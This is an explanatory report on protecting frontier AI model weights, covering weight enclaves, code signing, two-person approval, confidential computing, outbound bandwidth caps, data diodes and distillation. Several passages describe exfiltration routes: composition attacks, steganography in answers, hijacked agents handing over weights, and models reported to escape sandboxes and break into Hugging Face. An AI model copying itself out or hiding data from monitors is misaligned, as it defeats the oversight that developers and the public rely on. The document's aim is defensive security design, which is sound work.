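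Four months is probably too low an estimate of how far open models lag. It counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5 per cent of resampled results. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate raises the lag to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the gap it found on private benchmarks.

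The lag also varies by subject. By October 2026 it was 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and about 7 months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. For a safety team, the figure for its own subject is more useful than the average. Despite the lag, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 each. A team building a cybersecurity test could develop most of it on a model like that.

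An open model is usually enough while a researcher is still developing her method. She can use it to test whether her scoring program is reliable, whether a new way of training against deception has any effect, or whether a monitor detects an obvious attack. Lermen and colleagues, for example, needed only an open model, Llama 2, to show how little computing it takes to remove safety training.

A researcher has to repeat the work on the frontier model when her claim is about that model. Results from an open model can't show how often the company's model refuses dangerous requests, because that depends on the company's training. If an open model can carry out a dangerous task, a stronger model probably can too, but if the open model fails, the stronger one may still succeed. A monitor that catches every trick an open model tries may also miss those of a more capable model. Any finding that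 supports a decision to release a model therefore needs to be tested on the version the company will release.

The company may also have a small model of its own, trained with the same data and methods as the frontier model. It is a closer substitute than a public model because it will often share behaviors with the frontier model that a public model lacks. An older frontier model is closer still, but it may remain valuable to thieves and need nearly the same protection. Public models bring a different risk, because their files and the code that loads them come from outsiders. The flaws in the Hugging Face and PyTorch software suggest that public models belong on separate machines.

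### Develop on a stand-in, confirm on the real model

For most of this research, a sensible default is to develop on a stand-in for weeks and then run once on the real weights, through an approved job like the one for quantization. A researcher who thinks her work is an exception should be able to name the property of the real model that no stand-in has.

The final run should test a few candidates, because the one that does best on the stand-in may not do best on the frontier model. Wang and Kanamori measured seven repetition counts at three small model sizes, projected how the results for each would change with size, and kept three counts before training any larger model. For medical and legal text, those three included the best of the original seven at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Keeping the three counts that did best on the largest of the small models, without projecting,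 gave clearly worse results at 520 million. They estimated that their procedure would use about 66 per cent less compute than training with all seven counts at that size.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare 12 methods for training a frontier model to refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. She first tests them on two open models of different sizes, using 200 training runs over six weeks. If a method helps the smaller model but not the larger one, she drops it or finds out why. She keeps three methods and writes down how she expects them to rank on the frontier model. One approved job then trains an adapter on the frontier model with each method and returns the refusal rates. Without the open models, she would have needed access to the frontier weights for all 200 runs.

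Her written prediction is useful whatever the result. If the company keeps such predictions, it will learn which kinds of work its stand-ins are reliable for. Where they often fail, it can offer approved jobs more often, so researchers will have less reason to ask for the weights.

The rule must change for pre-training choices, because nobody can train three frontier models to compare three learning rates. The team can confirm those choices only at the largest size its budget allows, and then watch the early part of the real run for signs that the small-model results don't hold at full size.

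## Enclosing the steps that must compute with the weights

Stand-in models can replace the frontier model in much of the work, but training, fine-tuning and running the real model, and studying its internals, all require machines that hold its weights. A company can isolate those machines so that researchers send jobs in and get results back while the weights stay inside.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from frontier AI companies, has drafted a detailed design for such an enclosure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published as version 0.1 in March. The design is meant to withstand an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, with a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The draft is not binding, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare,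 such as buildings and chips.

### A network within a network

The outer layer of the design is an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models on it. Staff in other cities can join over encrypted links, but only from rooms that meet the same physical standard.

The weight enclaves are smaller, isolated networks inside this one. They hold the weights and only the software needed to compute with them. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

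| Place | What happens there | Which code may run |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Screening of data from outside for planted attacks | Screening tools |
| Air-gapped network, outside the enclaves | Writing code, running experiments, using lower-risk models | Unreviewed code in confined environments with few privileges |
| Weight enclave | Training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) | Only tested and signed code |

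Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of the experiments. The model runs inside the enclave, but the code it writes runs outside, in a confined environment that cannot read the weights. Researchers can therefore try new ideas quickly, as long as the code doesn't have to access the weights directly.

Machines inside an enclave run only programs on an approved list. The draft also prohibits interactive coding there, so a researcher can't open a notebook next to the weights and try one line after another. She can still propose any program, but other people have to approve it before it runs. She therefore loses what the first section called "own code beside the weights" and is left with something closer to fixed operations.

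The rule works only if the company defines "program" broadly. If the approved list includes Python, for example, and Python will run any script, anyone who can supply a script can run their own code. The list therefore has to cover scripts, libraries and drivers, and the company has to control configuration files that change what an approved program does.

Some people will need more freedom than this. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends reviewed and rate-limited interfaces for insiders, and isolation, such as an air gap, for the most flexible kinds of access. That would let a few researchers keep working interactively, but it would require trusting them more.

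### One job from first draft to result

The draft leaves the details of each job to the company. In a typical job, an engineer might want to know whether a faster kernel she has written is accurate enough on the frontier model's real weights. Her program would run the old and new kernels on the same 10,000 prompts, record the largest difference between their outputs in each of 120 layers, and compute a test score for each kernel. At four bytes per number, the 122 results would take up 488 bytes.

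The researcher first writes and tests the program outside the enclave, on a model of the same shape with random weights. This catches most crashes, but some faults may appear only with the real weights. She would normally look for the cause in the error log, but the log may contain pieces of the data the program was processing, including weights. The job should therefore return an error code from a short fixed list and leave the full log inside the enclave.

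A colleague then reviews the program to check that it sends out only the 122 numbers. A build service compiles the program from the source code that the colleague reviewed, because the engineer could submit something different if she compiled it herself.

Reviewers miss things, particularly in the outside libraries that a program loads. Thiergart argued in a May 2025 talk (*Security*) that SL5 would require radically simpler training software, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. The amount of code is also growing. About half of Google's new code was AI-generated by early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities*, and people can't read it all as closely as they once read each other's work.

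The build service then signs the program. It computes a hash, a short value that changes if even one byte of the program changes, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Machines in the enclave hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If someone alters the program after the review, the signature check fails and the machines do not run it.

A signature proves that the code is approved and unchanged, but the code may still be unsafe. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign any code. An old version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so the machines need a current list of the versions to accept.

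Two people then approve the run. Thiergart and colleagues require this for sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian, someone cleared at the highest of the company's five levels of trust. The pair should approve a specific request, such as a single run of a named program on a named checkpoint, with specified prompts and a deadline. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither half works alone.

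The second approver adds much less protection if he relies on the first. Suppose each of them misses one bad request in ten. If they judge independently, both will miss only one in 100. But if the second accepts the first one's decision half the time, both will miss about one in 18. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder, and a short, clear description helps approvers read each request properly.

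*AI Security Priorities* warns that review by two AI agents is weaker than review by two people, because agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and the same malicious input may fool both.

Once the two people have approved the run, the enclave checks the signature, loads the checkpoint and starts the program. Under the draft, accelerators also verify the code they execute, including the programs for individual operations. When the job finishes, a gate at the edge of the enclave checks that the output is 122 numbers in the expected format and sends them to the engineer.

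The gate can check the size and format of the output but not its meaning. A malicious program could report stolen weights in place of the differences. At two bytes each, 244 weights would fit into 488 bytes, so a thief would need about four billion runs to copy a model with a trillion weights. But a small secret such as a cryptographic key, which is usually only a few dozen bytes, could leak in a single run.

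### Approved operations that leak in combination

A reviewer may approve two operations that are each harmless alone but together reveal a secret. For example, if ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the average rises to $51,000 when an eleventh joins, neither average alone reveals anyone's salary. But someone who sees both can calculate that the newcomer earns 11 × $51,000 − 10 × $50,000, or $61,000.

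Thiergart and colleagues call the equivalent for AI hardware a composition attack. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, and the server it sits in normally decides their order. An attacker who controls that server could extract data by running approved operations in an unintended order. Checking each operation's signature doesn't prevent this, and according to the draft, neither does any mechanism in current confidential computing products.

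The draft describes two possible defences. One is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's own firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, so that the server has fewer operations to rearrange, and to verify that these kernels don't leak data alone or in combination.

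Both defences should be easier to use when the work hardly changes. A serving system repeats the same sequence for every token, while someone studying a model's internals may want a new sequence for each experiment. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either defence is practical for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability.

### Confidential computing

An attacker may also take over the enclave's own machines. In an ordinary server, the main processor, or host, runs the operating system and controls the accelerators. A company can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the accelerator has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker who controls the operating system may then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses three main mechanisms to protect the weights during computation.

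The first is memory isolation. The accelerator blocks the host from the part of the accelerator's memory that holds the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator must block the host before it starts decrypting them internally. It must then finish encrypting anything sensitive before it restores the host's access.

Attestation is a machine's proof of what it is running. Each accelerator contains a secret key installed at the factory. When it starts up, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings. A separate server holds the key that decrypts the weights. The server sends the accelerator a new random number, and the accelerator returns the number and the hashes in a report signed with its factory key. The server releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hashes match those of approved versions. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an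 old report. But attestation can't detect a flaw in the approved firmware, because the hashes will still match.

The third mechanism is encryption between chips. Weights, activations and gradients may travel between the chips that share a model, and someone could tap the connection. The draft requires the chips to verify each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange.

These protections now slow inference only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, and the loss shrank as more requests were handled together and inputs grew longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without the protection on a single machine with newer B200 accelerators. The loss was about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured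 software, but 30 to 40 per cent with the standard settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures.

Asad and Grunseid trace the loss to two sources. One is a fixed delay each time the host and the accelerator interact. A delay of 1 millisecond adds 10 per cent to a step that takes 10 milliseconds, but only 2 per cent if the machine handles more requests together and each step takes 50. The other is the encryption of traffic between chips, which slows the work more as traffic grows. Large training runs exchange a lot of data between chips, so a small loss in inference doesn't guarantee a small loss in training.

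Confidential computing may also slow research more than serving, because researchers change models more often. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites measurements in which switching models took longer under confidential computing. A serving machine can keep the same model loaded for weeks, but a researcher comparing 50 checkpoints has to load each one.

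The hardware on sale does not yet meet the draft standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the generation that includes the B200, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the main processor. If an attacker breaks that environment, the accelerator's protection may fail too. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to enforce these protections by itself, even against a host that the attacker fully controls. They advise companies to negotiate such features while a chip is being designed, because the features take years to develop and can't be added later.

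Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to stop. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections with fairly cheap equipment. The draft deals with this partly through shielded rooms and racks and a rule that two cleared people must be present at all times. A company can impose such measures more easily in its own data centre than in a partner's, so confidential computing alone is a weaker safeguard for weights on other people's premises.

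Most practical work so far concerns inference. *AI Security Priorities* describes joint projects by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into production. It lists confidential training and research as possible future work, although training involves equally sensitive material, such as unfinished checkpoints, private datasets and new architectures. Engineers would need new ways to monitor a job and investigate faults, since they could no longer inspect the machine's memory.

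### A sealed module for the weights

Even with confidential computing, a flaw in any one of dozens of hardware and software components may expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing these components with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. Banks already use a simpler device of this kind, the hardware security module, which signs transactions with a secret key that never leaves it.

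A secure weight module would accept an input and return the model's output, and its circuits would provide no operation for reading the weights. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The weights would sit in memory that the company can write only once. Inputs, intermediate results and outputs would use separate memory, connected to the weights only through fixed pathways. A separate monitor would look for invalid operations, and if sensors detected anyone trying to open the case, the module would erase the secrets inside. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary accelerator.

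Nobody has built such a module. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. It also suggests a target of keeping the loss of speed below 10 per cent. A model as large as the example would probably need many modules, and the designers would have to protect the links between them too.

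The design suits serving because a finished model's weights don't change and every request needs the same computation. Training changes the weights at every step, so it can't use write-once memory, and it would also need circuits for the backward pass. Researchers studying the model's internals need activations, which the module is designed to keep inside. Its designers could add functions, but each one would give attackers more to exploit and make the device harder to verify.

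Some safeguards for the module's outputs would also hinder research. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the module might return only the most likely tokens, hide the model's reasoning or add a little noise, to make the model harder to copy from its answers. A customer might not notice these changes, but a researcher often needs exact probabilities, for example to detect small improvements on a test that the model still fails.

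Nevo similarly separates serving from training in his proposal for highly secure data centres. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that support inference but not pre-training, partly so that a company could move a model there after training if it turned out to be unusually dangerous.

### What companies have described

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the computers on which the company trained its models in June 2024. Anyone who wanted access to storage that held weights needed approval from several people, and the access expired after a set time unless renewed. An internal service called AccessManager handled the requests and used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest suitable role, and people checked the suggestions. The network blocked outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved internet destinations. Engineers also needed approval from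 several people to change the software that ran the infrastructure.

OpenAI's system resembles the SL5 draft in some ways, particularly in its shared approval, but its network was not air-gapped. An approved request also gave someone temporary access to the storage, whereas in a weight enclave the engineer testing her kernel gets 122 numbers and never gains access to the storage. OpenAI also allowed exceptions where research required them and compensated with other safeguards.

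Practice elsewhere was probably uneven. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND prohibits at SL2 and above. She estimated informally that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. She left open whether a company could still offer inference at SL5.

Several companies have also shown interest in protecting weights with hardware. According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, Anthropic has co-published a paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for its highest-risk models. These are partly plans, so they don't show how much of each company's research already runs on such hardware.

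In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI described a much stricter research environment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Code written by models must now run in stronger sandboxes. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that breaking into one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold all the time. These rules are strictest for work with Astra, then an unreleased model, and for anything related to cybersecurity.

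The changes were expensive and delayed research. OpenAI had to examine its workloads one by one, and on 18 August a significant number were still on hold until engineers, giving priority to safety and alignment work, could move them to the new environment. Monitoring the models added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference it covered, many times the overhead Asad and Grunseid measured for well-configured confidential computing.

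OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its models, not to prevent theft of the weights. But a sandbox that stops a model's code from reaching the internal network also makes it harder for an attacker to use that code to reach the weights. OpenAI did not say whether its researchers can still run their own code in the processes that hold the weights.

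## Serving the model and limiting what leaves the enclave

Serving means running a finished model to answer requests from customers, staff and other programs. A serving machine takes a prompt, runs the forward pass to get the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Computing each token requires the weights, so they stay in the accelerators' memory while the service runs.

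One running copy of the model can handle many requests at once, but the number is limited. Suppose a copy of the trillion-weight example model can generate 50 tokens per second for each of 150 simultaneous users. A company with 30,000 simultaneous users then needs 200 running copies. Each machine also keeps a copy on its local disk, which brings the total to the 400 serving copies in the invented company's inventory.

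Customers, and researchers who ask the model to check their code, need only query access to these copies. The engineers who run the service also need to see how busy each machine is and restart any that fail, but they can do this with just a few counters and approved commands.

AI agents can also work with query access alone. An agent combines a model with an ordinary program, often called a harness, that carries out the commands the model writes. The harness sends the model a task, the model writes a command such as "run the tests", and the harness runs the tests and sends back the result. The harness doesn't need the weights, so it can run outside the enclave, where the agent has only query access to its own model. If the harness shares a machine with the weights, a command to copy a file might copy the model.

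The agent itself may try to send the weights out of the enclave. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes two ways this could happen. A malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved model and have it hand over its weights, or a capable model could leave its sandbox and copy itself to an outside server. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security.

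### How slow the exit has to be

Answers have to leave the enclave, so the company can't close the exit completely. It can make the exit too narrow for the weights, by capping the number of bytes that leave per second. The cap follows from a simple division:

outbound limit = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ time a theft should take

The smallest copy of the example model in the inventory was the four-bit file, at 0.5 TB. For stealing it to take at least a year, the limit on outgoing data is 500 billion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds, or about 16 kilobytes (kB) per second, which is 1.4 gigabytes (GB) a day. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data centre, could carry the file in 40 seconds.

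Both numbers in the division, the size of the stolen copy and the time the theft should take, are judgements. A thief might accept a worse copy at two bits per weight, which would be 0.25 TB and halve the limit. A year is a reasonable target for the time a theft should take because the best closed models have recently been less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a slower thief would gain little. A company confident it would notice a theft within days might choose a month instead, which raises the limit to about 190 kB per second. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to set the limit according to the model's size and the expected attacker, and list the thresholds as an open question.

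The limit has to cover all the exits together. Suppose a company serves the same model from 20 sites and lets each send out 16 kB per second. A thief who has broken into all 20 can take a different twentieth of the file from each and finish in 18 days. For the theft to take a year, each site could send out only 0.8 kB per second.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data. An attacker who controls the enclave's machines could change a software setting, but he can't make a device send faster than its hardware allows. The cap then works even if nobody notices the theft. Prompts can still enter at full speed, which especially helps agents because they often read far more (code, documentation, test results) than they write.

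A company still has to deliver new models to its serving sites, which would take a year per delivery over a connection capped at 16 kB per second. The draft standard forbids network connections between weight enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the cap, so someone carries the model to each site on a drive. The drives and their decryption keys form a separate route out of the enclave, which the cap does not protect.

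A rate cap designed to protect weights does not protect anything small. At 16 kB per second, a megabyte of training code can leave the enclave in about a minute.

### What 30,000 agents would send

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how its staff use AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

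Neither article gives the amount of text these agents produce, so the rest of the estimate needs assumptions. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens per second and each token takes 2 bytes, about half the size of the same English text without compression. The total is:

30,000 × 50 × 2 bytes = 3 megabytes (MB) per second

That rate is about 190 times the limit of 16 kB per second, and in two days it adds up to 0.5 TB, the size of the stolen copy. Under the limit, only about 160 agents could write at full speed.

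The estimate may be too high, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. If they write only a quarter of the time, the rate falls to 0.75 MB per second, which is still 47 times the limit. The estimate may instead be too low, because it leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and all of its customers.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and say that a company needs other controls if it is not. This assumption is weakest for the developers they mainly designed the standard for, which are close to fully automating their AI research and get most of their model's value from internal work. Such a developer would probably run more agents than anyone else. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had already raised the share of its computing used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold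 in six months.

Public products have the same problem. If 10 million customers each receive 5,000 tokens a day, the answers come to 100 GB, about 70 times what the limit allows. The draft avoids this by keeping all publicly accessible systems off the protected network.

A looser cap is still worth having. Suppose normal traffic is 3 MB per second and the company caps it at 6. A thief who uses the spare capacity needs about two days to take the file, compared with 40 seconds on the uncapped link. But the company has to catch him within those two days, whereas under the strict cap it would have a year.

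The company could limit what leaves the enclave partly by accounting for bandwidth. The serving software reports how many tokens it produced, and the gate at the edge of the enclave reports how many bytes went out. At 2 bytes per token, a million tokens should account for 2 MB, so 3 MB would need an explanation. A thief who controls the serving software can fake its count, so the company needs a second source, such as the number of tokens users received.

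Hidden messages are harder to detect. Someone who has tampered with the serving software might hide a little data in the wording of normal answers, a form of steganography. If every ten tokens carried one hidden bit, 30,000 busy agents would send out the whole 0.5 TB in about ten months, with no unusual traffic. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for steganography, but limiting the amount of text that leaves also reduces how much data can be hidden in it.

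### Sending less text

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic. The most direct is to move systems that handle a lot of data into the enclave, so their traffic never reaches the exit.

Reviewing monitoring transcripts inside the enclave can greatly reduce how much data leaves it. According to Raj, a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it happens, and the company's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. If each transcript has 50,000 tokens, sending out all the flagged ones would take 10 GB a week, slightly more than the entire limit. If a program inside the enclave reviewed them and sent out only the 50 that people will read, the total would be about 5 MB, which the limit allows in about five minutes.

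This works for graders, monitors and other programs that a company can review once and then leave alone. It doesn't work well for coding agents, because they constantly write and run new programs and a weight enclave admits only signed code. The agents' commands therefore have to cross the boundary, and the company has to make those commands shorter.

One way to reduce what leaves the enclave is to keep the model's reasoning text inside. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the harness needs only the command at the end. If reasoning makes up 80 per cent of the tokens, keeping it inside cuts the output from 3 MB per second to 0.6. Researchers would lose routine access to the reasoning, which often shows why an agent went wrong, but they could ask for individual transcripts. An automatic monitor inside the enclave could still read all of it.

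The enclave can also send out only the useful part of an answer. An agent that changes 20 lines of a 2,000-line file can send just those lines, about 1% of the text. In a test of 1,000 problems with 10,000 tokens per answer, the answers come to 20 MB, while a list of which answers were right takes 125 bytes, at one bit per problem.

The output leaving the enclave falls most when the strongest model writes only plans and weaker models outside carry them out. For example, the frontier model might design an experiment in 1,000 tokens, and a weaker model might then write 200,000 tokens of code and logs to run it. The weaker model can send back any number of questions and results, because only the frontier model's replies count against the limit on outgoing data.

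| What leaves the enclave | Assumption | Rate (kB per second) | Time to send 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 30,000 agents writing constantly | 3,000 | 2 days |
| Answers without reasoning | Reasoning is 80 per cent of tokens | 600 | 10 days |
| The same, with pauses | Agents write a quarter of the time | 150 | 39 days |
| Plans only | One plan of 1,000 tokens per agent per hour | 17 | 347 days |

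In this example, only the plans come close to the one-year limit. The answers without reasoning would fit within the limit if the company accepted a theft time of a month and the agents paused as often as assumed.

Whether plans are enough depends on the work. A weaker model can probably run a standard comparison of two learning rates from a good description. But if the frontier model is valuable because it writes better code, leaving the coding to a weaker model loses most of that value. The weaker model may also misread the plan and waste compute on the wrong experiment. Before choosing a limit, a company could measure these losses by running the same tasks twice, once with the frontier model writing only the plans and once with it also writing the code.

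The counters that engineers use to monitor the service also use some of the bandwidth allowed out of the enclave. If each of the 200 running copies sends 100 four-byte counters every minute, they use 8 per cent of the 16 kB per second limit. Sending them every second would take five times the limit. A program inside the enclave can average the counters and report a machine separately only when something looks wrong.

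### Anthropic's controls and RAND's data centres

Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other measures, and does not state the permitted rate.

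Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its other security would find it very hard to take the weights before being detected. The SL5 draft aims higher, with a hard cap that should hold even if nobody detects the theft. The ASL-3 safeguards also target less capable attackers, and they do not cover state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic or insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights.

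The controls were useful immediately, even with a high limit, because Anthropic's staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why before they could set one. This also improved their ability to detect intruders. A company can therefore start by measuring each system's outgoing traffic and setting the limit just above it, then lower the limit as it moves work into the enclave. Anthropic said it would keep improving the controls and thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

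Exceptions can undo most of this protection. If one machine that can read the weights keeps an uncapped link for debugging, a thief who controls that machine can copy them out in 40 seconds. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the next steps for its security controls in general.

Partners that host the model also need outbound limits, because a copy of the weights in a partner's cloud is as useful to a thief as one in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic requires these partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples include code review by several people, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models, but not outbound limits.

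RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, a purpose-built facility that only serves trained models and is meant to resist attacks by the most capable states. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a common type, a transmitter sends light down a fibre to a detector, and the detector's end has no transmitter to send anything back.

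An ordinary connection carries traffic both ways even when someone is only uploading a file, because the receiver has to confirm that each piece has arrived. An attacker who has broken into a machine can use that return traffic to control it and collect data from it. An inbound diode blocks return traffic, so an attacker can still send a malicious prompt but gets no reply on the same link. The receiver also can't ask for a lost piece again, so the sender has to include extra data for repairing errors.

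Diodes control only the direction of traffic, so the enclave still needs a limit on how much data goes out. The model's answers have to leave, and an outbound diode that carries them would carry the weights just as easily.

RAND also calls for formally verified protocols between the separate parts of the facility. To verify a protocol formally, engineers write down exactly what it may do and then prove mathematically that the design never does anything else. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to try. But a proof can't reveal a mistake in the written rules, and it becomes much harder as features are added, which is one reason RAND keeps the design minimal.

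Such a facility would have few connections to the outside, fixed software and tight limits on who can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for many other uses. A research company might use one to give a small group of approved users access to a finished model with dangerous abilities. The facility would be a poor place to compare new ways of serving the model, because each would need new software.

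RAND considers the technology ready to build such a centre today, but Thiergart and colleagues expect their weight enclaves to need accelerator features that are not yet on sale. Part of the difference is probably that an enclave must also support training and research. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the evidence so far is more about the parts than about a working facility.

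### What the answers give away

A limit on outgoing bytes protects the weight files, but distillation requires only the model's answers, which the company sends out willingly. If a rival collected a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, they would total 4 GB at 2 bytes per token. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.5 TB copy of the weights, and it would pass through an exit limited to 16 kB per second in about three days.

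Distillation doesn't give the rival the original weights. The rival needs its own model and the computing power to train it, and the result may copy the original well in some subjects and badly in others. Distillation still saves much of the time and cost of developing those abilities from scratch. Anthropic, for example, accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models.

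Outbound limits don't help against distillation, so companies look for suspicious customers. Distillers often spread their requests over networks of fraudulent accounts so that no single account stands out. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent.

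Across that range, a campaign of 2 billion tokens would keep between 20 million and 200 million. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a company can count only the campaigns it recognises. Distillers who lose most of their access may also concentrate on the most useful questions, which would make the harm to their models smaller than the fall in volume implies.

The company's records of its agents are another source of training data. At the assumed rate, 30,000 agents write 130 billion tokens a day, including reasoning that customers might never see. If the company stores these transcripts on an ordinary server, an intruder can take a large set of examples without prompting the model. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets to protect. Transcripts that nobody needs outside the enclave can stay there until the company deletes them.

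A model's answers reveal more about its weights when they include exact numbers, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, which some services have returned along with the text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes using such details, with only an ordinary customer's access, to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack also revealed the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

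The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the example model, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 26,400, it would hold about 5 billion weights, or half a per cent of the total. A thief couldn't run the model with that layer alone, but the attack also revealed design details that OpenAI had kept secret.

Sending out full probabilities would also use much of the exit's capacity. At 2 bytes for each of 200,000 tokens, the probabilities for one step of the model's output take up 400 kB, so an exit of 16 kB per second could carry one step every 25 seconds. Researchers can instead have the enclave send out a single number, such as the average probability of the right answer over a test. Customers and most agents receive only text.

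## Pre-training: running and repairing a long job without opening it

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of making a model, in which it is trained to predict text on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The weights change at every step, machines fail every few hours, and engineers watch the job day and night. Many of them can open the checkpoints because they restart the job and look for faults on the machines that hold the weights. But they base nearly all their decisions on small summaries, which a program can send out of a weight enclave.

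### From launch to hand-over

| Stage | What touches the weights | What engineers need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The training program, which fills the model with random numbers | Whether every machine started, and with which software |
| Data loading | Nothing | The share of text from each source, and any errors |
| Training steps | The forward and backward passes and the optimizer | Loss, gradient sizes, speed, machine health |
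| Checkpointing | The program that saves the weights and optimizer state | Whether the save worked, and the checkpoint's test scores |
| Failure and restart | The program that reloads a checkpoint | Which machine failed, and where training resumed |
| Change of settings | Nothing, or a new version of the training program | The old and new values, and the effect on the loss |
| Hand-over | The program that prepares and copies the final weights | Test scores and a hash of the file |

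When training starts, the weights are worthless to a thief. Engineers can therefore debug freely on the real machines for the first few hours, and the company can close the enclave later, perhaps after 1 per cent of the planned steps. When it does, it should reinstall the software on every machine in case someone has left a malicious program behind.

The program that loads the data needs only text, so it can run outside the enclave and send tokens in. Meta changed the data mixture several times while training Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It added non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and cut back sources that turned out to be poor. Each change is a new list of proportions, which a team can prepare without access to the model.

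Meta produced the final pre-trained model by averaging several late checkpoints. Like quantization, this can run as an approved job. The engineer chooses the checkpoints by their test scores. The job then averages them, puts the result in the store for fine-tuning and returns a hash.

### What the engineers watch

The loss should fall slowly throughout the run. Engineers also watch the gradient norm, a single number for the overall size of the gradient, because a sudden jump often means that training has become unstable. Reporting the norm for each layer helps them find where the instability started.

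These numbers take up little space. For the example model, the training program could report three numbers for each of 120 layers at every step (the sizes of the gradient and the weights, and the largest activation), plus five for the whole run. At four bytes each, that is 1,460 bytes. A one-byte health code for each of 10,000 accelerators adds 10,000 bytes. At 20 seconds per step, the total is about 570 bytes per second, or 4 per cent of the 16 kB limit in the previous section.

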